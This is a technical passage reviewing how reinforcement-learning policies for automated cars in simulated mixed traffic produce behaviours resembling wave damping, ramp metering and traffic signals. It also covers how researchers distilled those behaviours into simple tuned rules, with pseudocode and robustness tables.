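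Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the network fewer inputs. For a single automated car, Wu and colleagues found that cutting the inputs from all vehicles to the three local readings shortened training from about 24 hours to 6, and the traffic still came close to its best speed. However, a policy trained this way may not suit an open road. On a small ring, the effects of the automated car's actions travel round to the cars ahead of it, whereas on a highway they reach only the traffic behind. *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021), which preceded the 100-car test on a real highway, names this difference and the sudden changes in gap caused by lane changes as two obstacles to transfer.

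For tasks with several automated cars, more than one lane or an intersection, Wu and colleagues kept the long list of inputs. They described how the vehicles moved and wrote that the control laws behind those movements needed further investigation.

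## Behaviours the policies discovered, and how far they match traffic engineering

When a policy has too many inputs for a response map, researchers mostly describe its emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that extend over many vehicles and many seconds and for which the reward has no term. For example, if AVs gather cars into convoys, the convoys are emergent when the reward is the average speed of all cars, but not when it includes a bonus for driving in convoy.

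Many of these patterns look familiar to traffic engineers. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) reported in *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* that policies trained without a traffic model learned behaviours that engineers had earlier designed using one, such as stabilising a ring road and driving in platoons (closely spaced convoys).

How informative such a claim is depends on whether the policy and the engineered device share an appearance, an effect or a mechanism. They may only look the same, which a time-space diagram is enough to show. They may also have the same effect on traffic, measured in cars per hour or seconds of waiting, which can be tested by simulating both on the same road. Or they may share a mechanism, so that the same measured quantity changes the action in the same way. A shared mechanism is harder to establish because it requires a response map, or an experiment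 that changes one input and holds the others fixed, but it matters most for predicting what the policy will do on an unfamiliar road.

### Six simulated networks

Yan and colleagues trained policies for six small road networks in SUMO, using nearly the same method for each. In the three closed networks, the same cars keep circulating and the reward is average speed. In the three open ones, cars enter and leave, and the reward is the outflow, the number of cars that get through. Each policy has to work across a range of traffic densities, and the AVs do not receive the density as an input. When several AVs share a road, they all use the same policy network, each with its own local observations. Each AV can only accelerate, brake or do neither. The other cars follow the IDM with some random noise, and in the human baseline the AVs follow it too.

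| Network | AVs | What each AV observes | Human baseline | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ring, 230–270 m | 1 of 22 cars | Own speed; distance and speed of the car ahead | Stop-and-go waves | Settles at a constant speed, and the waves fade |
| Double ring, two lanes, 240–260 m | 1 of 44 cars, the only one that may change lane | Own speed and lane; nearest cars ahead and behind in both lanes | Waves in both lanes | Constant speed and a flickering turn signal; waves fade in both lanes |
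| Figure eight, one lane that crosses itself | 1 of 14 cars | Speed and distance from the crossing for every car | Cars cross one at a time, as at a stop sign | Gathers all the cars behind it into one line |
| Bottleneck, four lanes to two to one | 20% | Own speed and distance to the merge; nearest AV and nearest human-driven car behind it in the lane it will merge with | Smooth below 2,200 cars an hour; above that, cars nearly stop and take turns | Lets cars through in groups |
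| On-ramp joining a one-lane highway | 10% of highway cars, no ramp cars | Own speed; cars ahead and behind on the highway; the next car behind on the ramp | Merging cars make highway cars brake, and waves run back | Slows highway cars before the merge |
| Intersection, four approaches, no turning | 33% | Position and speed of the first and last car in the nearest groups | Cars take turns one by one | Groups cross together, in both opposite directions at once |

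The policies typically gained 15 to 60 per cent over the human baseline, but that figure depends heavily on the baseline. At the intersection and in the figure eight, the baseline gives one road priority and makes cars on the other slow almost to a standstill. This is realistic for a junction with a stop sign, but few engineers would leave a busy junction that way. A gain over simulated drivers therefore does not show whether a policy matches what engineers would have installed there. Testing that requires simulating the engineered device on the same road, which only some of the studies did.

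### Smoothing waves and lining cars up

On the single ring, the learned policy resembles wave-damping controllers such as FollowerStopper. Yan and colleagues also trained a "greedy" version, which was rewarded for the AV's own speed instead of the average over all 22 cars, and it drove in much the same way. This makes sense because the AV cannot pass anyone on a single lane. In the long run it travels only as fast as the cars ahead of it, and it gains by ending a wave that would otherwise come round again and stop it.

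In the figure eight, the AV first slows down until the other 13 cars have closed up behind it, then speeds up and leads them round in a single line, so cars on the two roads no longer have to take turns at the crossing. This behaviour has a less obvious counterpart in traffic engineering. The closest match is the platoon, but platoons normally save road space, while the benefit here comes from the empty stretch behind the last car.

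A rough calculation shows why the AV also has to choose its speed well. On the middle-sized track, the loop from the crossing back to the crossing is about 200 m long. With the gaps that the simulated drivers keep, a line of 14 cars fills the loop at about 7.6 m/s. If the line goes faster, the gaps grow, and the first car gets back to the crossing before the last one has cleared it. If it goes slower, the crossing stands empty for longer than necessary. The AV observes every car's distance from the crossing, so it has the information it needs to choose this speed. The diagrams do not establish whether the network computes anything like the length of the line.

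### Traffic signals without lights

An AV that stops at the intersection also holds up the cars behind it. When a third of the cars are automated, each AV has an average of two human drivers behind it. The trained AVs used this to let whole groups cross, switching the right of way between directions less often than human drivers did. They also coordinated with AVs on the opposite approach so that northbound and southbound traffic moved at the same time. A traffic signal's green phase similarly lets a group cross and can serve opposite approaches together. Switching less often increases throughput because at each switch, nobody crosses while the stopped cars accelerate again.

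Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, had already compared such a policy with simulations of three real signal schemes at the same junctions. The policy's reward was the number of cars that left the network minus five for each collision, with no term for forming groups or taking turns. The first signal scheme used fixed green times optimised by a search for each level of traffic, the second used equal green times of 25 seconds everywhere, and the third used MaxPressure, an adaptive method that provably maximises throughput in a simplified queueing model. Yan and Wu set the yellow and all-red times to zero, which favours the signals.

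Yan and Wu expected the AVs to do no better than the best traffic signal, because a signal can stop traffic at any moment, while AVs can do so only when one of them is at the front. With 33 to 50 per cent of the cars automated, the policies came close to the best signal's performance. On a pair of neighbouring two-way junctions, automating one third of the cars worked best. At 10 per cent, the whole network might have only three AVs, too few to control it. At 100 per cent it had about 30, which Yan and Wu think were hard to train together. Policies trained on the pair also did better than the baseline methods on a grid of nine junctions, without further training.

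The policy resembles traffic signals in both appearance and effect, and there is some evidence about the mechanism too. In one diagram, 1,000 cars an hour arrived on the eastbound lane and 700 on the northbound lane, and the eastbound groups were larger. An adaptive signal would also give the busier road more time. The network has no memory and no clock among its inputs, so it cannot be running a fixed timetable and has to base each decision on the cars' positions and speeds. But many rules would produce larger groups on the busier road, and the diagram is consistent with both "go when your own group is longer" and "go when the other road is empty".

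Policies can also behave like traffic signals because the reward directly encourages it. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 14 junctions in Colorado Springs and let AVs replace the signals at some of them. Each AV chooses between stop and go. Its reward is the average waiting time of the cars coming from its direction if it goes, and minus that amount if it stops. This is close to an instruction to serve the direction whose cars have waited longest, so the resulting behaviour is hardly emergent.

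The results were also less consistent than at the small junctions. When 80 per cent of the cars were automated and AVs controlled eight of the 14 junctions, the average wait fell from 6.17 to 5.09 seconds and throughput rose from 454 to 493 cars per 500 seconds. When half the cars were automated, three of the five arrangements had longer waits than signals alone, with waits of up to 7.92 seconds.

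### Ramp metering and the ALINEA law

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a highway entrance that lets cars on one or a few at a time. It exists because of the capacity drop, which means that fewer cars per hour get through a merge once a queue forms. Holding some cars back early can therefore get more through overall. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated bottleneck where no congestion formed at inflows below 2,300 cars an hour. Above 2,500, congestion formed almost every time and stayed until the inflow had been lower for a long while.

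The standard rule for setting the light is ALINEA, which Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville (1991) set out in *ALINEA*. Many earlier meters measured the traffic arriving from upstream, subtracted it from the road's assumed capacity and let the difference on from the ramp. If the assumed capacity was wrong, so was the result. ALINEA instead measures the traffic just after the merge and corrects the ramp flow step by step, as a thermostat corrects the heating:

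$$r(k) = r(k-1) + K_R\,\bigl[\hat o - o_{\text{out}}(k)\bigr]$$

$r(k)$ is the number of cars per hour that the meter lets onto the highway in the current interval, and $r(k-1)$ is the rate for the previous interval. The occupancy $o_{\text{out}}$ is the percentage of time that a car covers the detector downstream of the merge, $\hat o$ is its target, and $K_R$ sets the strength of the correction. A $K_R$ of 70 cars an hour for each percentage point worked well in the field.

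At the first Paris ramp, the target occupancy was 29 per cent. Suppose the meter has been letting on 900 cars an hour and the detector reads 32 per cent. The new rate is $900+70\times(29-32)=690$. If the next reading is 30 per cent, the rate falls to 620. Once the reading is 29 per cent, the rate stays the same, whatever the upstream traffic. The law uses occupancy because light traffic and a jam can have the same flow in cars per hour but differ in occupancy.

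A controller still has to turn the rate $r$ into red and green times. *Coordinated Ramp Metering Control based on Scalable Nonlinear Traffic Dynamics Model Discovery* (2025) uses a green of two seconds, enough for one car, followed by a red of $3600/r-2$ seconds. At 690 cars an hour the red lasts 3.2 seconds, and at the minimum rate of 200 it lasts 16. This makes drivers wait on the ramp. In a demonstration from *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of traffic controllers for SUMO, ALINEA held the occupancy near its target of 10 per cent once demand rose, while a queue grew on the ramp.

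In a six-month trial on the Boulevard Périphérique in Paris, ALINEA prevented congestion and raised throughput better than the other local strategies tested there.

### The on-ramp policy holds back the other road

Yan and colleagues say their learned behaviours resemble ramp metering, among other things. The AVs in their on-ramp network, like a ramp meter, thin out one stream of traffic to keep the merge moving, but they delay drivers on the highway rather than on the ramp.

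The AVs could not have held back the ramp traffic instead, because every ramp car had a simulated human driver. Even closing the ramp completely would have removed only a small part of the traffic, since the ramp supplied 300 cars an hour and the highway between 1,500 and 2,500. Slowing highway cars well before a merge is closer to a variable speed limit, another long-established way of controlling a bottleneck.

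The mechanism also differs, and the policy cannot be computing the ALINEA law. ALINEA uses a detector beyond the merge and adds a correction to its previous rate. The AVs have no such detector, and the network keeps no record of its past actions. Each AV observes its neighbours on the highway and one car on the ramp. It could still respond to congestion indirectly, because a queue at the merge eventually slows the car in front.

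*Expert Level control of Ramp Metering based on Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a neural network that learned to operate ramp meters in a simulation that models traffic with partial differential equations. The network controlled traffic about as well as a version of ALINEA that a renowned traffic engineer had calibrated. Both operate ramp meters with similar results, but the network may not have learned ALINEA's rule, since two rules can produce similar traffic while reacting to different inputs.

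### AVs as moving meters at a bottleneck

The learned behaviour matches metering most closely at bottlenecks. Vinitsky and colleagues modelled a reduced version of the road behind the toll plaza of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The trained AVs raised throughput by 20 per cent when they made up 5 per cent of the cars. At 40 per cent of the cars, they raised it by 33 per cent and equalled a simulated traffic light that ran a version of ALINEA on the same road.

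An AV meters traffic by stopping in front of the bottleneck. When it moves off, the human drivers behind it follow. If $p$ is the share of AVs, each one has on average $1/p-1$ human drivers behind it, so it releases an average of $1/p$ cars at a time, including itself. That is 20 cars at a share of 5 per cent, ten at 10 per cent and two or three at 40 per cent. The simulated traffic light let two cars through on each green. At low shares, therefore, the AVs release cars in much larger groups than the light does, and the right waiting time depends on how many cars are behind them. A policy trained at a share of 10 per cent was too cautious at 40 per cent, so it did much worse there than one trained for that share.

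Human drivers can also get around this kind of meter by changing lanes. In most of the experiments, vehicles could not change lanes. When Vinitsky and colleagues allowed lane changes, drivers moved into whichever lane was flowing, and throughput fell sharply when AVs made up a small share of traffic.

The researchers also hand-coded a controller based on ALINEA for the AVs. Each AV used the number of cars in the bottleneck to compute how long to wait at the entrance. They tried a grid of settings for this controller, but the trained networks outperformed it at every share of AVs. If a network matches the throughput of a traffic light running ALINEA, while AVs running ALINEA fall short of it, the network is probably doing something other than ALINEA, or at least something more.

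Vinitsky and colleagues gave some of their networks only what a car's radar could measure, without a count of the cars in the bottleneck. These networks let through only about 100 fewer cars an hour than those that had the count. The researchers suggested that the policy might not depend on the count, that an autonomous vehicle (AV) might infer it from the speed of the cars it could see, or that AVs might signal it to one another through their spacing and speed. Their experiments did not show which explanation was correct.

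In the later study by Yan and colleagues, the AVs at the bottleneck make the merging lanes take turns less often, so that a group from one lane passes at once. This looks more like a signal at the merge than a limit on the inflow, even though the roads in the two studies are much alike. *Leveraging the Capabilities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does report a limit on the inflow. In severe congestion, the AVs in that simulation slowed down between 200 and 400 m along the road, which reduced the number of cars reaching the lane drops.

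### How much of the likeness the designers put in

Vinitsky and colleagues set up their problem in ways that favoured metering, so it is no surprise that the network learned it. The network controlled the AVs only on the road segment just before the bottleneck, and elsewhere they drove like ordinary simulated cars. Yan and colleagues describe this restriction as a way to encourage metering, though Vinitsky and colleagues' stated reason was to avoid unusual patterns at the entrance. They also multiplied the network's output by eight, which makes hard braking more likely at the start of training, because they wanted the cars to stop before the bottleneck.

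One set of inputs even included the waiting time that the hand-designed controller would have chosen, so that a network could begin by copying it. This hint does not explain the result, because the networks with the highest throughput worked from radar readings and overall traffic measurements, without the waiting time. The restricted segment and the stronger braking applied to all of them.

The reward can also make cars stand still for reasons unrelated to traffic. Vinitsky and colleagues describe two cars in front of a bottleneck, with a reward for the number of cars that get through. If both go, they cause congestion and each receives 1. If only one goes, traffic flows better and the reward is 2. But a car that has left the road receives nothing more, so the waiting car gets the 2 and the one that went gets 0. Each car then has an incentive to wait, and both may stay where they are. On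 a diagram, a reader could easily mistake AVs that stand still for this reason for a meter. To remove the incentive, the researchers sent cars back to the start of the road during training instead of letting them leave.

Earlier studies also used rewards that encouraged particular behaviour on the other road networks, so the steady speeds their policies learned are hardly discoveries. On ring roads, the reward penalised acceleration, which favours a constant speed. In the figure eight and at the on-ramp, it favoured a target speed that the researchers had picked.

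Yan and colleagues removed the acceleration penalty, used only average speed or outflow as the reward, and let the AVs act along the whole road. The AV on the single ring still settled at a constant speed, and the average speed was similar to that of a policy trained with the penalty. So the penalty did not produce the wave damping.

Results were more mixed at the bottleneck, where the unrestricted policy was compared with a retrained version of a 2018 method by Vinitsky and others that restricted control to certain segments. The unrestricted policy did better up to 2,200 cars an hour and worse from 2,300 upwards. The restriction may have biased the policy towards an engineer's idea, but it helped in heavy traffic, where metering matters most, and training without it did not find anything as effective there.

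Even the 2022 networks reflect many design choices that favour familiar behaviour. The researchers decided which cars were automated, and human drivers could not change lanes or turn at the intersection. They also chose the inputs. At the intersection, each AV receives data on the first and last car of each "chain", which consists of an AV and the human drivers directly behind it. The researchers chose this unit because an AV can control the drivers who follow it. The network therefore receives traffic already divided into the groups it later releases. Retraining it with a plain list of individual cars would show how much this division contributes to its behaviour.

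### A turn signal that slows the next lane

The behaviour learned on the double ring has no counterpart in traffic engineering. The AV drives in the outer lane but can change lanes. When the reward is the average speed of all 44 cars, it settles at a constant speed and stays in its lane, but its turn signal flickers on and off. The simulated drivers in the inner lane react to the signal, and the waves fade in both lanes.

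Yan and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in SUMO, but add that a real driver might also slow down when a car in the next lane signals a move into the space ahead. That is plausible for a single signal. Drivers seem much less likely to keep reacting to a car that signals repeatedly and never changes lane, and nobody would approve such a car for the road. The policy did succeed on the measure in its reward, with the best average speed in almost every setting.

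The greedy version is rewarded for the AV's own speed, not for conditions in the inner lane. It also flickers its turn signal frequently, but the waves in the inner lane continue. Yan and colleagues could not say what distinguishes the two patterns of flickering and left the question for further investigation.

The flickering in the greedy policy's diagram may well be noise. Someone who saw only the other policy's diagram would probably conclude that any flickering slows the inner lane. Both diagrams show vertical strips wherever the signal is on, with no visible difference in timing that would account for the result. Replaying the successful policy with the same number of signals at random times would test whether timing matters. If the inner lane's waves came back, the timing would matter, and the next step would be to find out which cars are alongside when the signal comes on. If they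 did not, the explanation would have to lie elsewhere, for example in how often or how long the AV signals.

### Road rules that nobody programmed

Traffic rules are also a kind of engineering, and Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) tested whether they emerge when every car is automated. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, they trained cars in a simple two-dimensional simulator. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, a penalty of 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and small penalties for abrupt changes of action and for the distance still to go. The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object along each of a fan of rays.

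The policies reportedly produced seven behaviours. The cars stopped at traffic signals, kept to lanes, and let the car that arrived first at an intersection leave first. They signalled to the car behind, formed fast and slow lanes on a highway, kept a safe distance, and slowed down for pedestrians at a crosswalk.

Imperfect perception and crowding mattered most. The researchers made perception worse by deleting a random share of the lidar rays at each step. Cars with less reliable sensors obeyed the signal more often, whereas a car that sees everything can cross on red whenever there is a gap. The cars also kept to their lanes more consistently when a quarter or half of the rays were missing, but training no longer worked well with three quarters missing. A car that was alone at the intersection did not need the signal. A few cars moved around one another as if on a roundabout, and they settled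 into two lanes on the right-hand side of the road only when there were more of them.

Varying the noise and the number of cars while keeping the reward fixed gives better evidence about causes than a diagram of one trained policy. The results suggest that the cars use signals and lanes to make up for what they cannot see. Engineers and lawmakers have similar reasons for such rules, so the match with traffic engineering extends, at least partly, to why the behaviour exists.

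Some of the seven behaviours match human road rules less closely than their names suggest. The cars received the traffic signal as one of three numbers, and Pal and colleagues decided which number to call red after watching the trained cars. This is legitimate, since red is itself a convention, but it means that the cars agreed on a meaning of their own and did not learn ours. They also settled on their own fast lane, with the faster cars gathering on the right, whereas in countries that drive on the right the fast lane is on the left. At the intersection, a car that arrived earlier also left earlier about 85 per cent of the time.

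The cars kept a safe distance 98.45 per cent of the time, compared with 99.56 per cent for human drivers in nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. This distance is $\Delta v^2/2a_{\max}$, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed and $a_{\max}$ the strongest possible braking. It is the braking distance used in FollowerStopper's boundaries, and is considerably shorter than the gap a driving school would recommend. A car closer than that can no longer avoid hitting a leader that holds its speed, and the reward already penalises collisions. A car that is not closing in on its leader meets the requirement at any distance. The high percentage therefore shows little more than that the cars had learned not to crash.

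### Self-interested cars that sort themselves

In the six networks and at the bottlenecks, the AVs mostly worked for a common goal, but car companies may prefer to sell cars that work for their owners. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, asked whether such cars would still improve traffic. They use the term collective rationality for an outcome in which each group of drivers pursues its own interest and neither automated nor human-driven cars end up slower than in fully mixed traffic.

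The simulation used a three-lane ring road of 1,000 m, with AV shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent at four traffic densities. The network controlled only the AVs' lane changes, and the IDM controlled their speed. Each AV's reward was its own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. In the baseline, SUMO's standard lane-changing model replaced the network.

Under the trained policy, the AVs changed lanes less often and the human drivers more often, and the two groups gradually separated. By the end of one run in which three quarters of the cars were automated, the AVs were mostly in the left and middle lanes and the human drivers mostly in the middle and right lanes. Maximum flow rose by 90, 130 and 98 cars per hour per lane at the three AV shares. The sorting is emergent in the strict sense, because no term in the reward refers to convoys or separate lanes. The reward does penalise lane changes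 directly, so the drop in the AVs' lane changes is not emergent.

Chen and colleagues propose that the benefit comes from the sorting, and their own settings support this. An AV follows another AV at a time gap of 1 second and a human driver at 1.25 seconds, while human drivers keep 1.5 seconds behind any car. If a share $p$ of the cars is automated and the order is random, an AV has a human driver in front of it with probability $1-p$, which makes its gap a quarter of a second longer. Perfect sorting would therefore shorten the average gap by $0.25\,p(1-p)$ seconds per car. This is about 0.06 seconds when half the cars are automated and 0.05 at either of the other shares. The measured gain in flow was also largest when half the cars were automated. The calculation explains why sorting helps, but not how each AV chooses its lane. The calculated saving depends entirely on the assumption that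 AVs follow each other more closely than they follow human drivers.

By the strict definition of nobody losing, some of the 12 scenarios failed. All of them passed only when the researchers allowed each group to be up to 4 per cent slower than in the baseline. The AVs needed this larger allowance, while 1 per cent was enough for the human drivers.

Chen and colleagues estimated whether human drivers or AVs gained more by fitting a bargaining model from their earlier work to the simulated speeds. In this model, separating the two groups frees road space, and in the best fit human drivers get 65 per cent of it and AVs get 35 per cent. They suggest that people in AVs may be less inclined to seek an advantage on the road because they can already work or rest during the trip. The simulation doesn't include passengers, so this cannot explain the trained cars' behaviour. The lane-change penalty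 is a likelier cause, since it applied only to the AVs and penalised them for leaving a slower lane when a human driver would have moved.

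## Derived policies: writing the observed behaviour down as a rule

A time-space diagram may show an automated car settling at a constant speed, or letting the next lane through in groups. Writing such a description as a rule and using the rule to control the car is one way to find out how much the description leaves out. Yan and colleagues did this for all six of their road networks. They call the results derived policies, which are simple rules, each with one or two tuned numbers, that a person writes after watching how a trained neural network drives.

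Distillation records what the network observed and did, often many thousands of times, and fits a simpler policy to those records. On the ring road, the fitted policy would have to reproduce the network's acceleration at every tenth of a second. A derived policy, by contrast, is linked to the network only by a person's description of its behaviour, such as "it settles at a constant speed", and the speed in the rule is tuned to give the best traffic. If the network settled at 3.7 m/s but traffic flowed better at 3.8 m/s, the tuning would pick 3.8 m/s, even though the rule would then match the network less closely.

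Yan and colleagues meant the tuned rule to serve as a "gold-standard policy" against which they could measure a network that behaves similarly. They also wanted a short rule because it is easier to analyse before it is used on a road. They validated the rules against the learned strategies by comparing average speeds and outflows, but did not count how often a rule and its network choose the same action.

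### Four steps from network to rule

1. Train a network that performs well over a range of traffic densities.
2. At each density, watch videos and time-space diagrams of the network's driving, and note behaviour that recurs at several densities.
3. Write that behaviour as a rule with one or two adjustable numbers.
4. For each density separately, simulate every combination of numbers on a grid and keep the best one.

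The second step depends on how a person describes what they see on the screen. On their project page, which has videos and diagrams for each road network, Yan and colleagues label the behaviour at the bottleneck "alternating behavior at merges", but in the article they write that the automated cars reduce alternation. Both descriptions fit because the lanes still take turns, but the cars go through in groups. Someone working from the label alone could easily write a rule that makes the cars alternate one by one, which the simulated human drivers already do in heavy traffic.

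The fourth step limits how complicated a rule can be. With 20 candidate values for each number, a rule with one number needs 20 trials, a rule with two needs 400, and a rule with five needs 3.2 million. Each trial takes several simulation runs, because the traffic is partly random.

Yan and colleagues scored each policy over ten simulations. Simulated human drivers first built up congestion for up to 500 seconds, and the policy then drove for up to 1,500 seconds before measurement began. The scores therefore cover only settled traffic, and a rule that took 20 minutes to clear a wave could score as well as a network that took one minute.

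| Road network | What the rule does | Tuned numbers | Same numbers at every density? | Information the network does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ring | Holds a target speed | 1 speed | No | Length of the ring |
| Double ring | Holds a target speed, never changes lane | 1 speed | No | Length of the ring |
| Figure eight | Holds a target speed | 1 speed | No | Size of the track |
| Bottleneck | Waits near the merge while the next car in the other lane is human-driven | 2 distances | Yes, wherever the rule is active | Inflow rate |
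| On-ramp | Holds highway cars to a target speed before the merge | 1 speed | Yes | Congestion further ahead |
| Intersection | Stops and goes by a timetable | 2 phase lengths | No | A clock and the inflow rates |

### A target speed on the closed roads

The rule for the single ring is the simplest:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    target = tuned speed for a ring of this length
    if own speed < target:  accelerate at 75% of the limit
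    if own speed > target:  brake at 75% of the limit
    otherwise:              keep the speed
```

The rule does not depend on the car ahead. If that car brakes in a wave, the automated car continues at its target speed until SUMO's safety checks slow it down. FollowerStopper also holds a set speed, but its own formula includes regions for slowing and stopping.

The rule also makes the car accelerate or brake as hard as its limits allow unless its speed exactly equals the target. That hardly ever happens, so the car keeps switching between the two. With a limit of 2 m/s² in both directions, for example, each step would change its speed by 0.15 m/s. These changes would not be noticeable on a time-space diagram, but a passenger might feel them.

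The best target depends on the length of the ring. The simulated drivers have SUMO's default minimum spacing of 2.5 m and time gap of 1 second. With 22 cars of 5 m each on a ring of circumference $C$, the uniform-flow formula then gives approximately

$$v_{\text{target}} \approx \frac{C}{22} - 5 - 2.5 = \frac{C}{22} - 7.5$$

with $C$ in metres and the speed in m/s. At 250 m the target is about 3.9 m/s. It rises from about 3.0 m/s on the shortest ring, 230 m, to 4.8 m/s on the longest, 270 m, so no single speed could suit them all.

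This is an idealised estimate that did not come from the grid search. It ignores the random noise in the simulated drivers' accelerations, which a slightly lower target would help to absorb. Lowering the target by 0.1 m/s gives the automated car 2.1 m more room. At about 4.2 m/s on the 250 m ring, its gap would shrink to zero.

The network's average speed nearly matched the rule's, but this is weaker evidence of similar driving than it may seem. On a single lane, all 22 cars have the same average speed in the long run, so two policies with equal scores give the automated car the same average speed even if it brakes and accelerates differently.

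On the double ring, Yan and colleagues used the same rule and did not let the car change lanes. The rule has no equivalent of the network's flickering turn signal, so it cannot calm the inner lane, and the average speed of all 44 cars was nearly always lower than under the network. The automated car itself sometimes went faster under the rule, which damped the waves in its own lane better. A score based on the outer lane alone would have favoured the rule and hidden the effect of omitting the signal.

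For the figure eight, the researchers again searched for the best target speed. The network first slows down to gather the other cars and then speeds up, but a rule may not need a separate instruction for this, because the other drivers want to go faster than the target speed and close up behind a car they cannot pass.

The network came close to the tuned speed on every track, although it does not receive the track's size. As a rough guide to the range of speeds this required, a line of 14 cars just fills the loop at about 5 m/s on the smallest track and 10 m/s on the largest.

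### Two distances at the bottleneck

The bottleneck rule has two tuned distances, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both measured from the merge:

```
every 0.5 seconds, for each automated car i:
    if the inflow is 2,200 cars an hour or less:
        drive like a simulated human driver
    else:
        j = the next car behind i in the lane that merges with i's lane
        if j is human-driven
           and i is less than x1 from the merge
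           and j is less than x2 from the merge:
            brake fully
        else:
            accelerate fully
```

Suppose an automated car reaches the merge and the next car in the other lane is human-driven. The automated car stops and lets the other car pass. It also waits for each human-driven car after that, until the next one in line is automated. Then the first automated car goes, and the human drivers behind it follow. The automated car in the other lane now has a human-driven car next to it, so it stops.

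So the lanes take turns in groups, each made up of one automated car and the human drivers behind it. When 20 per cent of the cars are automated, a group has five cars on average. The distance $x_2$ keeps an automated car from waiting for a car that is still far away.

The rule and the network had similar outflows at most inflow rates. The main exception was 2,200 cars an hour, where the capacity drop sets in and the network handled the transition better.

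Yan and colleagues give two different switching points, which makes the rule's poor result at 2,200 cars an hour hard to interpret. In their pseudocode and main text, the automated cars drive like human drivers up to and including 2,200 cars an hour. In the caption of the outflow plot, they do so only up to 2,100. If the pseudocode is correct, the rule was switched off at 2,200, so the poor result is that of human drivers and the switching point should be lower. If the caption is correct, the rule was active and failed to prevent the capacity drop, which would mean that the network does something the rule leaves out. The published code should show which version produced the plot.

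### The bottleneck rule with other drivers

The thresholds $x_1$ and $x_2$ came from a search with one kind of simulated driver. To test how much they depend on that driver, Yan and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed, set the inflow to 2,600 cars an hour and varied the IDM's parameters. The table gives the outflow in cars per hour.

| Simulated drivers | Human driving only | With the rule | Gain |
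|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | 1,476 | 1,787 | 21% |
| Acceleration 1 m/s², braking 1.5 m/s² (default 2.6 and 4.5) | 1,476 | 1,619 | 10% |
| Acceleration 2 m/s², braking 3 m/s² | 1,476 | 1,779 | 21% |
| Time gap 0.5 s (default 1 s) | 1,696 | 2,040 | 20% |
| Time gap 0.75 s | 1,540 | 1,953 | 27% |
| Time gap 1.25 s | 1,456 | 1,632 | 12% |
| Desired speed 15 m/s (default 30 m/s) | 1,463 | 1,679 | 15% |
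| Desired speed 20 m/s | 1,474 | 1,750 | 19% |
| Minimum spacing 2 m (default 2.5 m) | 1,514 | 1,843 | 22% |
| Minimum spacing 3 m | 1,440 | 1,736 | 21% |
| Exponent 2 (default 4) | 1,458 | 1,724 | 18% |

The remaining settings gave gains of 20 or 21 per cent. The rule therefore helped with every kind of driver tested, although even at the default values nearly a third of the intended 2,600 cars did not get through. SUMO drops cars that have no room to enter, so the results exclude their waiting time.

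Sluggish drivers reduce the gain most. With human driving alone, the outflow stays at 1,476 whatever the acceleration, and Yan and colleagues conclude that weak acceleration does not explain why car-by-car alternation is slow. Under the rule, however, whole groups have to start from a standstill, so slow acceleration probably reduces the outflow more. The lowest acceleration and braking values in the table are those Wu and colleagues used for their ring-road drivers. If those values are typical, the expected gain is 10 per cent.

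The gain also shrinks when drivers are cautious, falling to 12 per cent at a time gap of 1.25 seconds. The test does not include longer gaps, although Chen and colleagues gave their simulated human drivers 1.5 seconds. The figure for 0.5 seconds is less certain than the rest, because the outflow with only human drivers had a standard deviation of 222 cars an hour over the ten runs, compared with two or three in most other settings. Congestion perhaps formed in only some of the runs.

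This test did not include the network, so the results show that the rule is robust to different drivers, but not whether it is more or less robust than the policy it came from.

Some indirect evidence suggests that watching a network helped produce a better rule. After watching one, Yan and colleagues wrote a rule in which an automated car waits until the next car in the other lane is also automated. This rule came close to the network's outflow. At a similar bottleneck, Vinitsky and colleagues tested a rule based on ALINEA, in which an automated car waits for a computed length of time, and it performed well below their networks.

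The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models of human driving and different shares of automated cars. Showing that the idea taken from the network is better would require simulating both rules on the same road.

### Holding cars back before a ramp

At the on-ramp, the rule slows highway cars well before the merge:

```
for each automated car on the highway:
    if it is still far from the merge:
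        if the highway ahead is congested:  target = 0
        else:                               target = tuned speed
        bring own speed towards the target
```

The same tuned speed was best at every inflow from 1,500 to 2,500 cars an hour. This makes sense if the target speed limits the flow. At 10 m/s, the simulated drivers keep a headway of about 17.6 m, so no more than about 2,050 cars can pass a point in an hour, however many arrive from upstream. The best limit would then depend on the merge and the ramp traffic, which were the same in every test.

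The rule and the network had similar outflows throughout. But the rule receives information about congestion ahead of each automated car, while the network receives information only about the car's nearest neighbours. Yan and colleagues point out that this makes the network's task harder.

### A timetable for the intersection

The intersection rule works like a traffic signal with fixed times. $t_H$ and $t_V$ are the lengths of the horizontal and vertical green phases:

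```
every 0.5 seconds, for each automated car:
    if it is 15 m or more from the crossing:
        drive like a simulated human driver
    else:
        t = simulation step modulo (tH + tV)
        green road = horizontal if t < tH, otherwise vertical
        if the car is not on the green road:             brake fully
        else if human-driven cars are still crossing:    brake fully
        else:                                            accelerate fully
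```

The rule has no yellow phase. Yan and colleagues tuned both phase lengths for each combination of horizontal and vertical inflow, but the rule still did not perform as well as the network. Under the rule, traffic sometimes ended up crossing one car at a time. Yan and colleagues suggest that the network is effective and robust.

The rule may be too crude. It changes phase at set times even if nobody is waiting on the other road, whereas the network can respond to the groups of cars it observes. Another likely cause of the lapses is that only the automated cars follow the timetable, and they cannot hold back a human driver who arrives first on the road where traffic should be waiting.

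A rule that gave the green phase to the longer queue would be almost as short. Testing it would help show whether the network's advantage comes from responding to queues or from something any kind of signal would miss.

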